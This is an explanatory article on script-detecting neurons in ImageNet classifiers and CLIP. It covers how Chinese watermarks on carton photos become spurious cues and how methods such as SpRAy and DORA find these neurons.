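# Neurons that detect Latin and Chinese script in ImageNet classifiers and CLIP, and whether they survive fine-tuning

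## What is a text-detecting neuron?

A text-detecting neuron is a unit in an image-recognition network whose output rises when the image contains writing. Researchers have found such units in networks that were not deliberately trained to read. Some respond to Chinese characters, some to Latin letters, and a few to a single word. A script detector is a neuron that responds to the characters of a given script, regardless of their meaning.

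ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos from which many networks learn, includes pictures with watermarks, which are writing laid over a photo. For example, a product photo of a broom might have a Chinese seller's name printed across the middle. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes ImageNet photos of cartons with Chinese characters, usually near the centre, and often a domain name or timestamp in the bottom-right corner.

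### From photo to class score

A network turns the broom photo into numbers layer by layer. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for finding unusual neurons, defines a neuron more broadly, as the whole computation from the image to a unit's output. On this definition, a neuron is a function *f* that takes an image *x* and returns one number, *f(x)*.

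Most of the networks in which researchers have found script detectors are convolutional. A convolutional neuron, or channel, applies the same small set of weights at every position and so produces a grid of numbers, its activation map, in which each cell corresponds roughly to a region of the photo. In the last feature layer of DenseNet121, a widely used convolutional network, the grid is 7 by 7. Bykov and colleagues reduce it to a single number by averaging:

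$$f(x) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7} A_{ij}(x)$$

Here $A_{ij}(x)$ is the value in row *i* and column *j*. If a channel responds to Chinese characters, the cells around the seller's name have high values, and the average is higher than for the same photo without the name. The average does not preserve where the writing was. Without changing the network, an analyst could use the highest value instead of the average, which would give a small watermark more influence on the result.

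The feature layer is the last layer before the class outputs. It has 1,024 channels in DenseNet121 and 512 units in ResNet18, another common network. Everything up to and including this layer is the backbone. On top of it sits an output layer with one raw score per class, the logit:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\, f_k(x)$$

The logit of class *c* is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, and the softmax function then converts all the logits into probabilities. Features that respond to bristles or long handles would probably have positive weights for "broom". If a script detector also has a positive weight for "broom", the seller's name raises that logit. If its weight is close to zero, the logit hardly changes however strongly the neuron responds, so finding a script detector does not show that predictions depend on it.

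A logit is also a function from an image to a number, so researchers can examine it as they would any other neuron. Bykov and colleagues found photos that strongly activate both the "broom" and "safe" logits in ResNet18, even though the two objects look nothing alike. The photos had watermarks in common.

### ImageNet classifiers and CLIP

A standard ImageNet classifier learns from about 1.28 million photos, each labeled with one of 1,000 object classes, such as "broom". There is no class for watermarks or for writing in general, although a few classes, such as "book jacket" and "web site", are for objects that usually include writing. For the broom photo, the classifier receives only the pixels and the label "broom", with nothing to indicate that the seller's name is irrelevant.

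CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes how an image encoder and a text encoder were trained together on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into a vector of the same length, so images and texts can be compared. In each training step, CLIP computes the similarity between every image and every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It then adjusts its weights so that the true pairs score higher and the roughly one billion mismatched combinations score lower.

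A user can classify the broom photo with CLIP by writing a sentence for each candidate class, such as "A photo of a broom." and "A photo of a mop." CLIP selects the sentence whose vector is most similar to the image's vector. The similarities serve as logits, and the user can change the classes without further training.

Writing plays a larger role in this way of learning because a web caption may repeat words visible in the photo, and recognising those words helps to match the two. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) suspect that the photos themselves also contribute, because words on products, signs and labels often appear right beside the thing they name.

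### How one backbone ends up in many applications

Pretraining is the initial training on a large, general dataset. Few users train a model from scratch. A company that wants to sort photos into 20 kinds of cleaning products can take a pretrained DenseNet121 and replace its output layer, which has 1,000 ImageNet logits, with a new one that has 20.

Linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the new output layer, which here has 20 × 1,024 weights and 20 constants. Fine-tuning continues to train all or most of the network, including the backbone's roughly seven million weights. Linear probing leaves a script detector in the backbone unchanged, because the same photo still produces the same activation. Only the weight that each new logit gives to the detector can differ. Fine-tuning can change the detector itself and every earlier layer that feeds it, and only testing the detector afterwards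 can show what remains of it.

The literature often uses "fine-tuning" more loosely. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) uses it for retraining only the last layer on top of a frozen backbone, which is linear probing as defined above. The difference matters for any claim that a detector "survived fine-tuning", because linear probing cannot change a detector in the frozen backbone.

Radford and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning generally gives better accuracy. They still evaluated CLIP mainly with linear classifiers, because fine-tuning adapts the features to each new dataset and can hide what pretraining failed to learn.

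Developers often reuse pretrained networks because pretraining takes a lot of computation and the resulting features are useful for many tasks. The largest convolutional version of CLIP took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors. ImageNet backbones take far less computation, but they still need more than a million labelled photos, which a hospital or a small firm rarely has. Developers have used pretrained networks to classify images, locate objects in them and divide them into regions. A neuron that formed partly on sellers' watermarks can therefore end up in systems whose builders never looked at the original photos.

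### Script, words and meaning

"The network responds to text" can describe three different abilities, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence of another.

The least demanding ability is responding to the strokes of a script. A neuron with this ability gives a high value for the broom photo, and it would give a similar value if somebody replaced the seller's name with random Chinese characters. It need not tell one character from another. Bykov and colleagues used random characters to test the neurons that DORA had picked out, so that they could rule out a response to specific words or phrases. The writing need not be a watermark either. *B-cos Networks* (2022), a study of image classifiers designed to be easier to interpret, examined the 500 images that most strongly activated one "watermark neuron". The neuron responded consistently to text, whether it was laid over the image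 or part of the scene.

Recognising particular letters or words requires more than detecting that text is present. A network that can do this produces outputs that distinguish two sellers' names in the same script. According to Radford and colleagues, ImageNet features respond to the presence of text but are too coarse for this, while CLIP can do it to a fair degree. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford with first observing, during CLIP's development, that it was learning to read.

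Materzyńska and colleagues tested CLIP's reading by having it match pictures of printed strings to the correct string among 20,000 candidates. It succeeded for 76% of real English words and 62% of nonsense strings of three to eight random letters. CLIP had most likely never seen the nonsense strings in photos, so memory of how familiar words look cannot explain the result. Its reading is still uneven. In tests by Radford and colleagues, CLIP without further training identified 90% of words in cropped photos but only 51% of house numbers in street-level pictures. It scored 88% on handwritten digits, less than a simple classifier that worked directly on the pixels. All of these tests used Latin letters or digits, so they do not show how well CLIP recognises individual Chinese characters.

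Connecting a word to its meaning is a further step. If the watermark on the photo were the Chinese word for "broom" instead of a seller's name, a network with this ability would relate the writing to pictures of brooms. CLIP's image encoder does link written words to what they name, but much more weakly than the image and text encoders do together. Materzyńska and colleagues tested the image encoder alone by comparing ordinary photos with pictures of written class names and checking whether the most similar name was the right one. It was right for 10.6% of ImageNet photos, where chance is 0.1%, and for 15.6% of photos from a collection of 365 scene types, where chance is about 0.3%. When the text encoder processed the class names, as it usually does, the figures were 57% and 37%.

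There is also some evidence for whole sentences. Radford and colleagues turned sentences from film reviews into images and trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Its accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as a simple method that works on the text itself and ignores word order. The best of 56 other image models reached 59%, not far above guessing.

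These scores describe the output of an entire encoder, so they do not show which neurons are responsible. However, a single neuron can respond to both a word and its meaning. OpenAI reported one in CLIP that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. This neuron is not a script detector, because most writing in Latin letters would not activate it. The script detectors in ImageNet classifiers respond to almost any string in their script and show no sign of responding to its meaning.

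### Spurious cues and typographic attacks

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with a class in the training data but isn't part of the class itself. For example, if training photos of brooms have sellers' Chinese watermarks more often than photos of other objects do, a classifier can use the watermarks to predict "broom", but this stops working on photos from other sources. Researchers also call reliance on such a cue a shortcut or a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of people around it.

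An early example also involves horses. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photos for testing image recognition, and about a fifth of its horse photos have a tag in the corner naming their source. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) traced a classifier's decisions to the pixels that contributed most. For some horse photos, these were the pixels of the tag. Cutting out the tag lowered the "horse" score considerably, and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The classifier's excellent accuracy on the benchmark had not revealed the problem.

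That classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches, rather than a neural network. A neural network that the same researchers fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC relied on the horse and rider, and its decision barely changed when the tag was removed. For aeroplanes, though, it relied partly on a spurious cue, the padding at the image borders, which was mostly plain blue in those photos.

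Whether a script detector responds to a spurious cue depends on the class being predicted. The DORA study treats both Chinese and Latin detectors in ImageNet networks as Clever Hans artefacts because ImageNet has no class for watermarks. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues found that the classes most sensitive to Chinese characters, including "broom", have no inherent connection with text, while sensitivity to Latin letters is highest in classes such as "web site" and "book jacket". The second paper's narrower view is better, because Latin letters are fair evidence for a book jacket, and the same neuron becomes a problem only when the network uses it to predict a class unrelated to text.

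A typographic attack adds written words to an image so that a model identifies the image by those words instead of by what it depicts. The best-known example is an apple with a note reading "iPad" stuck to it. OpenAI described such attacks on CLIP in 2021 and pointed out that they require only pen and paper.

### Units 768 and 427

The two best-documented script detectors are in the feature layer of DenseNet121. Unit 768 responds to Chinese characters and unit 427 to Latin letters. Bykov and colleagues found them with DORA, generated synthetic images that activate them strongly, and collected the ImageNet photos with the highest activations. They also measured how the two neurons respond to added random characters, and examined both again after fine-tuning the whole network on chest X-rays. In the broom photo, unit 768 should respond to the seller's name. If the photo also had a web address,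 unit 427 should respond to it.

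## Why does a classifier with no class for writing learn to detect it?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to raise the probability of the correct class for each photo. The classifier can learn any feature that helps with this, even one that nobody labeled. Writing can help, and training does not distinguish between writing that is part of the object, like the title on a book jacket, and writing that happens to accompany the object in the training photos, like a seller's name across a picture of a cardboard box.

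With the standard loss for classification, each photo changes the weight that connects feature *k* to class *c* in proportion to

$$(y_c - p_c)\, f_k(x)$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $p_c$ is the probability the network currently gives to class *c*. If a channel responds to a photo of a book jacket, its weight for "book jacket" rises and its weights for all other classes fall. Training also changes the earlier layers, and it pushes the channel's response to this photo in the direction of

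$$\sum_c (y_c - p_c)\, w_{ck}$$

This sum is positive when the channel's weight for the correct class is higher than its average weight over all classes, counting each class by its probability. So if a channel happens to respond slightly to letters and has a fairly high weight for "book jacket", training strengthens its response to letters.

### Writing that belongs to the object

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues found channels that respond to text as early as 2015. Their paper, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, presented software that displays every channel's activation map for live webcam video. They ran it on a network almost identical to AlexNet, an early and influential ImageNet classifier, and found channels for text, faces, flowers and fruit in the last two of its five convolutional layers. The text and face channels kept responding as the researchers moved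 themselves and various objects around in front of the camera.

ImageNet has no class for faces either. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the network learned to identify text and faces because they provide partial information that helps it decide the class later. They compared this with an earlier finding that networks trained only to recognise scene types, such as living rooms and playgrounds, develop detectors for chairs, books and sofas. The explanation is plausible, but watching a channel respond to text does not show which classes use it. Their observation was also about text in general, not any one script.

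Detecting text helps a classifier recognize web sites and book jackets. It should keep helping after training, because new photos of them will also contain writing, wherever the photos come from.

### How researchers found the Chinese watermark

Writing that only accompanies an object is harder to notice. It does no harm to accuracy as long as the test photos come from the same source, and nobody looks through more than a million training photos. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who discovered the source tags on horse photos, did so with heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a class score. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score and distributes it backwards through the network. Neuron *i* receives

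$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the share that neuron *j* in the next layer has already received, and $z_{ij}$ is what neuron *i* contributed to the activation of neuron *j*. The shares in each layer add up to the original score, and so do the final values of the pixels.

A person can examine a few dozen heatmaps, but not all the heatmaps for a large dataset. The same researchers therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups. For one class at a time, it works as follows:

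1. Compute a heatmap for each photo of the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size, which makes them faster to compare.
3. Measure how similar the heatmaps are to each other and link each one to its nearest neighbours. Photos that the network classified for similar reasons end up close together in the resulting graph.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes this graph, its Laplacian. A graph that falls into exactly four separate pieces has four eigenvalues of zero, so a jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue suggests four groups.
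5. Look at some photos and heatmaps from each group and decide whether the network's reason is a good one.

SpRAy groups heatmaps instead of photos because two photos can look very different and still get their score from the same tag in the corner. It found four groups for the horse classifier. The score came from the horse and rider in one group, from hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and from the source tag in the other two, one with upright photos and one with wide ones. SpRAy also showed that the neural network used image padding to recognise aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by eye.

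That dataset had 20 classes. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, adapted SpRAy to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where reading the eigenvalues of every class by hand is impractical. They used the eigenvectors to give each photo a short list of coordinates, and grouped the photos by these coordinates several times, with a different number of groups each time. They then scored each grouping *C* by its separability *R(C)*, which is high when the groups are far apart compared with the spread inside them. The score of a class is the average over all its groupings:

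$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

Here $\mathbb{K}$ is the set of groupings. A high τ means the network classifies some photos of the class for clearly different reasons than others.

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues searched by hand for suspicious cues in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good predictor of such a cue. In the other two sets, the score was hardly better than chance. SpRAy can therefore help people choose which classes to inspect, but a class with a low score may still have a suspicious cue, and a person still has to judge what each group has in common.

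They applied the method to VGG-16, another convolutional network, and found two watermarks in the class "carton" (cardboard boxes). One consists of Chinese characters in the centre of the photo, and the heatmaps assign part of the "carton" score to them. The other, in Latin letters in the bottom-right corner, comes from the Chinese online marketplace Alibaba and also occurs in many other ImageNet classes. They also found that for "stole", a type of shawl, the network relied partly on the heads of shop mannequins.

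A simpler search would probably have missed the watermark. Anders and colleagues tested a method that looks for photos with unusual activations inside the network. When they put a small grey square on 10% of the photos in CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, and changed those photos' labels to "airplane", the method separated the altered photos perfectly (AUC 1.0). When they put the square on a quarter of the genuine airplane photos and left the labels alone, it did no better than chance (AUC 0.50). An airplane with a square on it still has the features of an airplane, just as a carton with a watermark still looks like a carton.

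SpRAy does not catch every case either. *Disentangled Explanations* later re-examined VGG-16, using the carton watermark as a known example. The best of four SpRAy groups distinguished watermarked cartons from the rest with an AUC of 0.842, compared with 0.909 for the paper's own method.

### Where the watermark comes from

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) described the same watermark and presented it as new, although Anders and colleagues had already reported it. They add that the writing in many of ImageNet's carton training photos names a carton factory or a contact person there. They suspect that the correlation between cartons and the watermark existed on the web before ImageNet was assembled. This makes sense, since few people other than manufacturers and sellers have a reason to publish photos of plain cardboard boxes.

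The names differ from photo to photo, but the script, position and general look stay much the same. A feature that responds to Chinese characters in general therefore helps identify more cartons than one that responds to a particular name. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' finding that a watermark can influence predictions even if its text differs from that of the training watermarks.

None of the 50 carton photos in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to measure accuracy, has the watermark. ResNet-50, another common ImageNet network, classifies only 24 of them (48%) correctly, compared with 76% of validation photos overall. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing watermark. On its own, this comparison is weak evidence, because 50 photos is a small sample and some classes are harder than others. Cartons may well be one of the harder classes, since *Disentangled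 Explanations* reports that VGG-16 often ranks "carton" among its top three answers for crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Better evidence is that ResNet-50 recognises many more of the cartons when a Chinese watermark is added to the validation photos.

Li and colleagues also found the watermark outside ImageNet, on carton photos in LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web with versions of 400 million and about two billion images. Developers have trained versions of CLIP on LAION, so those models had the same correlation in their data. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a different collection, so the LAION photos are only indirect evidence about its data. The examples also do not show what share of LAION's carton photos have a watermark. Still, they suggest that collecting more photos from the web does not remove a correlation that is already common there.

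### Why training uses a cue it does not need

A classifier generally uses the watermark on carton images, even though it could in principle recognise a carton by its shape alone. Anders and colleagues show why with two classes of points on a plane. One class lies above the other, so height alone separates them, and a logistic regression trained on these points learns a level boundary halfway between the classes. When they shift some points of one class far to the right and train again, the boundary tilts. It still classifies every point correctly, but a point's horizontal position now affects the result.

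The reason is visible in the formula for the weights. Let the shifted class be cartons, let *o* (the height) measure how box-like the object looks, and let *a* (the horizontal position) be 1 for a photo with a watermark and 0 for one without. The probability of "carton" is

$$p = \sigma(w_o\, o + w_a\, a + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty, $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(w_o^2 + w_a^2)$, that keeps the weights small. Each step changes the watermark's weight $w_a$ in proportion to

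$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\, a_i \;-\; \gamma\, w_a$$

where *N* is the number of photos and $y_i$ is 1 for cartons. Only watermarked photos count in the sum, because *a* is 0 for all others, and every watermarked photo in the training data is a carton. The expression therefore becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{watermarked}} (1 - p_i) \;-\; \gamma\, w_a$$

Suppose the classifier starts with $w_a = 0$, relying on shape alone, and gets every photo right. Because σ is always below 1, $1 - p_i$ is positive for each watermarked carton, so $w_a$ begins to rise. It stops rising only when the penalty balances the sum, which happens at a value above zero. The trained classifier therefore always uses the watermark, as long as some cartons have watermarks and no other photos do.

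The penalty adds to this because it is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large weight. Suppose a watermarked carton has *o* = 1 and *a* = 1 and needs a total score of 2. Using shape alone takes a weight of 2, whose square is 4. Using both features takes two weights of 1, whose squares add up to 2. Cartons without a watermark would then score only 1, so training settles on a compromise that depends on how many cartons have a watermark.

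After training, a watermark adds $w_a$ to the "carton" score of any photo, including one of a broom. Training accuracy does not reveal this effect because it is perfect both before and after the boundary tilts.

In this example the watermark is an input from the start, but a real network has to build a feature for it and does not always do so. Anders and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are normally white. They trained ten networks, one for each digit, colouring a fifth of that digit's examples and using a different colour each time. All ten networks classified 98 to 99% of ordinary white digits correctly. When the researchers coloured every test digit, accuracy fell below 30% for the five networks in which the digit coloured in training was 0, 3, 6, 7 or 9, and most of the wrong answers were that digit. The networks for 2 and 4 had learned little or nothing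 about the colour. The share of coloured examples was the same each time, so correlations of the same strength can have very different effects. The reason is unclear because both the digit and the colour varied between networks.

### Are Latin detectors spurious too?

There is a strong case that Chinese detectors are spurious. Besides "broom", the classes that react most to Chinese characters in Bykov and colleagues' survey of 20 networks include "monitor", "apron" and "safe". The survey also found classes whose logits fall when Chinese characters appear, but found no such effect for Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits. The training rule above would produce such classes, because each watermarked carton lowers the detector's weight for every class except "carton".

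There are good reasons to apply the term to Latin detectors too. The Alibaba watermark is in Latin letters and, like the factory's name, is not part of the carton. A channel that responds to Latin letters in general will respond to both this watermark and a book's title, so both kinds of text may have helped form it. The survey does not rule this out. The classes it found to react most to Latin letters can be explained without watermarks, but a class that reacts less could still rely on them.

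The Alibaba watermark probably had less influence on training than the Chinese one. It appears in many classes, so it is a weak clue to a photo's class. It is also small and close to the edge, so random cropping during training may often have removed it. When Anders and colleagues added it to validation photos, it had only a weak effect on VGG-16.

Whether a cue is spurious also depends on what the classifier is for. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that associating horses with source tags is valid within their dataset. Similarly, a company that sorts product listings from Chinese wholesalers could find the carton watermark useful for years, but it wouldn't help in a recycling plant, because no photo from the plant's cameras would have one. Anders and colleagues say that whether a cue counts as Clever Hans or harmless often depends on expectations and expert knowledge.

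## How can such neurons be found without knowing what to look for?

SpRAy needs the training photos and a person to inspect the groups of heatmaps class by class. DORA searches the neurons themselves and needs neither photos nor a list of suspicious features. Bykov and colleagues expected a neuron that detects something unrelated to the task, such as watermarks, to behave differently from the rest of its layer. DORA therefore measures how similarly the neurons in a layer behave and picks out the outliers.

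### Generating images for each neuron

The analyst first chooses a layer, usually the feature layer, because developers reuse it for new tasks. For each neuron in it, DORA generates images that the neuron responds to strongly, its activation-maximisation signals. It starts from random noise and changes the image step by step:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \epsilon\, \nabla_q f(x(q_t))$$

The numbers in *q* are the strengths of wave patterns that add up to the image *x(q)*. Using these instead of pixel colours reduces meaningless fine noise in the result. The gradient gives the direction in which the activation of neuron *f* rises fastest, and ε sets the step size. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so a pattern that activates the neuron in only one exact position is strengthened only a little.

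Starting from different noise can produce different images, so DORA generates several per neuron. For DenseNet121, Bykov and colleagues generated five for each of the 1,024 neurons, or 5,120 in total.

Real photos could serve the same purpose, and people find them easier to interpret. Bykov and colleagues also define a version of their method that splits a dataset of photos into blocks and takes the photo with the highest activation from each. It uses several photos because a single top photo can mislead. For example, the photo that most strongly activates ResNet18's "Siberian husky" logit is from the class "dogsled".

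However, photos can only reveal a concept that appears in the dataset. Unit 744 in the last convolutional layer of one CLIP model responds to Star Wars. ImageNet has no Star Wars images, so the ImageNet photos that activate this unit most are misleading, while the synthetic images show clearly what it detects. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so an analyst cannot search it for better examples. The problem can also affect networks whose training data are public. ImageNet's validation set has no watermarked cartons, so an analyst who used only that set would miss the most obvious examples.

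### From images to distances

DORA next shows every neuron's images to the whole layer and records the responses. Let $\mu^i_j$ be the average activation of neuron *j* on the images generated for neuron *i*. For two neurons, this gives two short lists of numbers, one for each neuron's images:

$$r_{ij} = (\mu^i_i,\ \mu^i_j), \qquad r_{ji} = (\mu^j_i,\ \mu^j_j)$$

The pair-wise Extreme-Activation distance depends on the angle θ between these two vectors:

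$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2}}$$

Suppose neuron A responds to Chinese characters and neuron B to fur. On A's images, A has an average activation of 10 and B of 2. On B's images, A has 1 and B has 8. The cosine of the angle between (10, 2) and (1, 8) is

$$\frac{10 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 8}{\sqrt{104}\,\sqrt{65}} \approx 0.32$$

and the distance is about 0.58. Now suppose both neurons respond to Chinese characters, and their vectors are (10, 9) and (9, 10). The cosine is then about 0.99 and the distance only 0.05. Two neurons that do not respond to each other's images at all have a distance of 0.71. Larger values, up to 1, occur only if one neuron's images push the other's activation below zero.

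The layer-wise distance uses the same formula but compares the responses of the entire layer, so in DenseNet121 each vector has 1,024 entries. Other neurons can therefore decrease or increase the distance between A and B. If a third neuron has an activation of 6 on both sets of images, the vectors become (10, 2, 6) and (1, 8, 6), and the distance falls from 0.58 to 0.49.

With photos, Bykov and colleagues first rescale each neuron's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. DORA has no photos to calculate these figures from, so it uses the raw activations. Adding a constant to them changes the distance between neurons, even though the neurons respond to the same things as before. Adding 10 to all four numbers in the first example gives (20, 12) and (11, 18), which reduces the distance from 0.58 to 0.24. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but found that synthetic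 images and photos usually gave similar angles for the 1,000 logits of ResNet18. The agreement improved when they ran more optimisation steps.

### Mapping the layer and flagging outliers

Bykov and colleagues map the distances with UMAP, a standard algorithm that places points on a plane and keeps close neighbours together as far as possible. On the map of ResNet18's logits, classes with related meanings form visible groups.

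DORA finds unusual neurons with the Local Outlier Factor, which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced in *LOF* in 2000. It compares the density of points around a given point with the density around that point's neighbours. A neuron whose nearest neighbours are 0.3 away is an outlier if those neighbours are only 0.1 from each other, but not if all neurons in that part of the layer are about 0.3 apart.

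The calculation looks at the *k* nearest neighbours of each point *p*, a set written $N_k(p)$. It first defines a slightly smoothed distance from *p* to a neighbour *o*:

$$\text{reach}(p, o) = \max\{k\text{-distance}(o),\ d(p, o)\}$$

Here *k*-distance(*o*) is the distance from *o* to its own *k*-th nearest neighbour. Using it as a minimum stops small random differences between very close points from affecting the result. The density around *p* is 1 divided by the average smoothed distance to its neighbours, and the outlier factor is the average ratio of the neighbours' densities to the density around *p*:

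$$\text{LOF}(p) = \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{density}(o)}{\text{density}(p)}$$

If a neuron's average smoothed distance is 0.3 and each of its neighbours has an average of 0.1, their densities are 3.3 and 10, so the neuron's outlier factor is 3. Breunig and colleagues prove that points deep inside an evenly spaced cluster have a factor close to 1.

The choice of *k* determines how large a group can be and still count as unusual. Breunig and colleagues show this with three groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. The points in the smallest group are strong outliers for *k* from 10 to 35, but those in the middle group become outliers only at 45, and those in the largest group never do. Breunig and colleagues recommend trying a range of values and keeping each point's highest factor. Bykov and colleagues searched ResNet18 with a single value, 20.

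The factor ranks the neurons, and the analyst chooses what share of the layer to flag as outliers. Bykov and colleagues usually set this share at 1%.

### Do the distances match known similarities?

Nobody has a list of what the neurons in a feature layer detect, so Bykov and colleagues tested the distances on logits, whose intended concepts are known. They compared the distances between logits with the distances in meaning between the names of the classes. Three of the four measures of meaning came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from general to specific. One of them, the Wu-Palmer distance, is

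$$1 - \frac{2\,l(\text{root}, a)}{l(\text{root}, c_1) + l(\text{root}, c_2)}$$

where *l* counts the steps between two entries and *a* is the most specific category that contains both classes. Two dog breeds that are each ten steps below the root and share a category at step eight have a distance of 0.2. The fourth measure used Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the text in which it appears.

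The score is the correlation between the two sets of distances, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Across eight ImageNet networks and the four measures of meaning, the layer-wise distance averaged 0.50 with photos and 0.40 with synthetic images, while Pearson correlation between the neurons' activations on photos averaged 0.43. For eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the same three averages were 0.56, 0.40 and 0.46. The pair-wise distance with synthetic images scored lowest on both datasets, at 0.35 on ImageNet and 0.36 on CIFAR-100.

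The Extreme-Activation distance is therefore the best of the tested measures when photos are available. Its synthetic version, which needs no photos, does slightly worse than a simple correlation computed from photos. Bykov and colleagues call the synthetic version "on par" with the others, which slightly overstates its performance. The scores behind these averages also vary widely between networks. The layer-wise synthetic distance scored 0.53 for a vision transformer and only 0.16 for ShuffleNetV2, a small convolutional network.

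We shouldn't expect any measure to score close to 1 in the comparison with WordNet, because classes can look alike without being related in meaning. For instance, the "zebra" and "lionfish" logits of ResNet18 respond to each other's photos because both animals have stripes. The small distance between these logits correctly reflects that visual similarity, but it still counts against the method in the comparison.

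### Can it find classes that do not belong?

In a second test, closer to the real purpose, Bykov and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on 200 photo classes from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the ten handwritten digits of MNIST. They gave five outlier methods only the distances between the 210 logits and checked whether the digits stood out. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen digit gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen photo class.

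| Outlier method | Pearson | Photos, pair-wise | Photos, layer-wise | Synthetic, pair-wise | Synthetic, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Feature bagging | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Isolation forest | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| One-class SVM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
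| Average | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

On average, three of the four Extreme-Activation distances did better than Pearson correlation, but the results depended heavily on which outlier detection method was combined with which distance. The Local Outlier Factor separated the digits perfectly with the pair-wise synthetic distance but did much worse with the pair-wise distance from photos. Isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, did little better than chance with the layer-wise synthetic distance.

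To search ResNet18's feature layer, Bykov and colleagues combined the Local Outlier Factor with the layer-wise synthetic distance. This combination had a good but imperfect score of 0.87 in the test. The test was easier than a real search because white digits on a black background look nothing like photos, and each digit had its own logit. A script detector in a feature layer has no label of its own, and the writing it responds to appears on photos of ordinary objects.

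### Is an outlier an undesired neuron?

DORA found script detectors in three ImageNet networks, including units 768 and 427 in DenseNet121. But being an outlier is weak evidence that a neuron has learned something undesirable.

DORA's cut-off fixes the number of outliers in advance. With a cut-off of 1%, DORA flags about ten of DenseNet121's 1,024 neurons, and it would flag about as many in a network with no faults. It also misses neurons just outside the cut-off. Unit 768 was among the first ten, but unit 427 appeared only after Bykov and colleagues raised the cut-off to 3.5%, which flagged 35 neurons. An analyst who does not know what to look for cannot tell which cut-off is right.

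In the searches at 1%, DORA flagged 29 neurons: six in ResNet18 (the paper gives the number as five but lists six), 13 in MobileNetV2 and ten in DenseNet121. Bykov and colleagues identified six of the 29 as detectors of Chinese characters. They do not establish whether the other 23 respond to anything undesirable, or how often unflagged neurons do. Without these figures, we can't calculate how much more likely a flagged neuron is to be a problem than an unflagged one.

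DORA may also fail if many neurons in a layer share the same undesired behaviour, according to Bykov and colleagues. The three groups of points in *LOF* show why, because a point surrounded by many similar points doesn't register as an outlier. DORA can miss neurons in small groups too. In ResNet18, it flagged one detector of Chinese characters, and the researchers found six more by examining the neurons closest to it on the map.

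Conversely, an unusual neuron may be harmless. In CLIP, the strongest outlier responds to white backgrounds, and the other five flagged neurons seem to detect rare but natural things. CLIP was trained on a much wider range of images than ImageNet classifiers were, so more of its neurons may detect things that few other neurons detect.

Finally, a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and DORA's distance averages over them. Suppose a neuron responds to both writing and stripes, and half of the images generated for it show writing while the other half show stripes. A second neuron that detects only writing has an activation of 8 on the first half and 0 on the second, and a third that detects only stripes has the reverse. Both average 4 across all the images. The first neuron therefore seems moderately similar to both, and nothing in its vector shows that it has two functions.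 A large spread among the responses to its individual images would be a warning sign, but DORA discards the spread when it takes the average.

DORA is therefore best used to draw up a shortlist of neurons. An analyst still has to test each one, for example by adding random characters to photos.

### How far can synthetic images be trusted?

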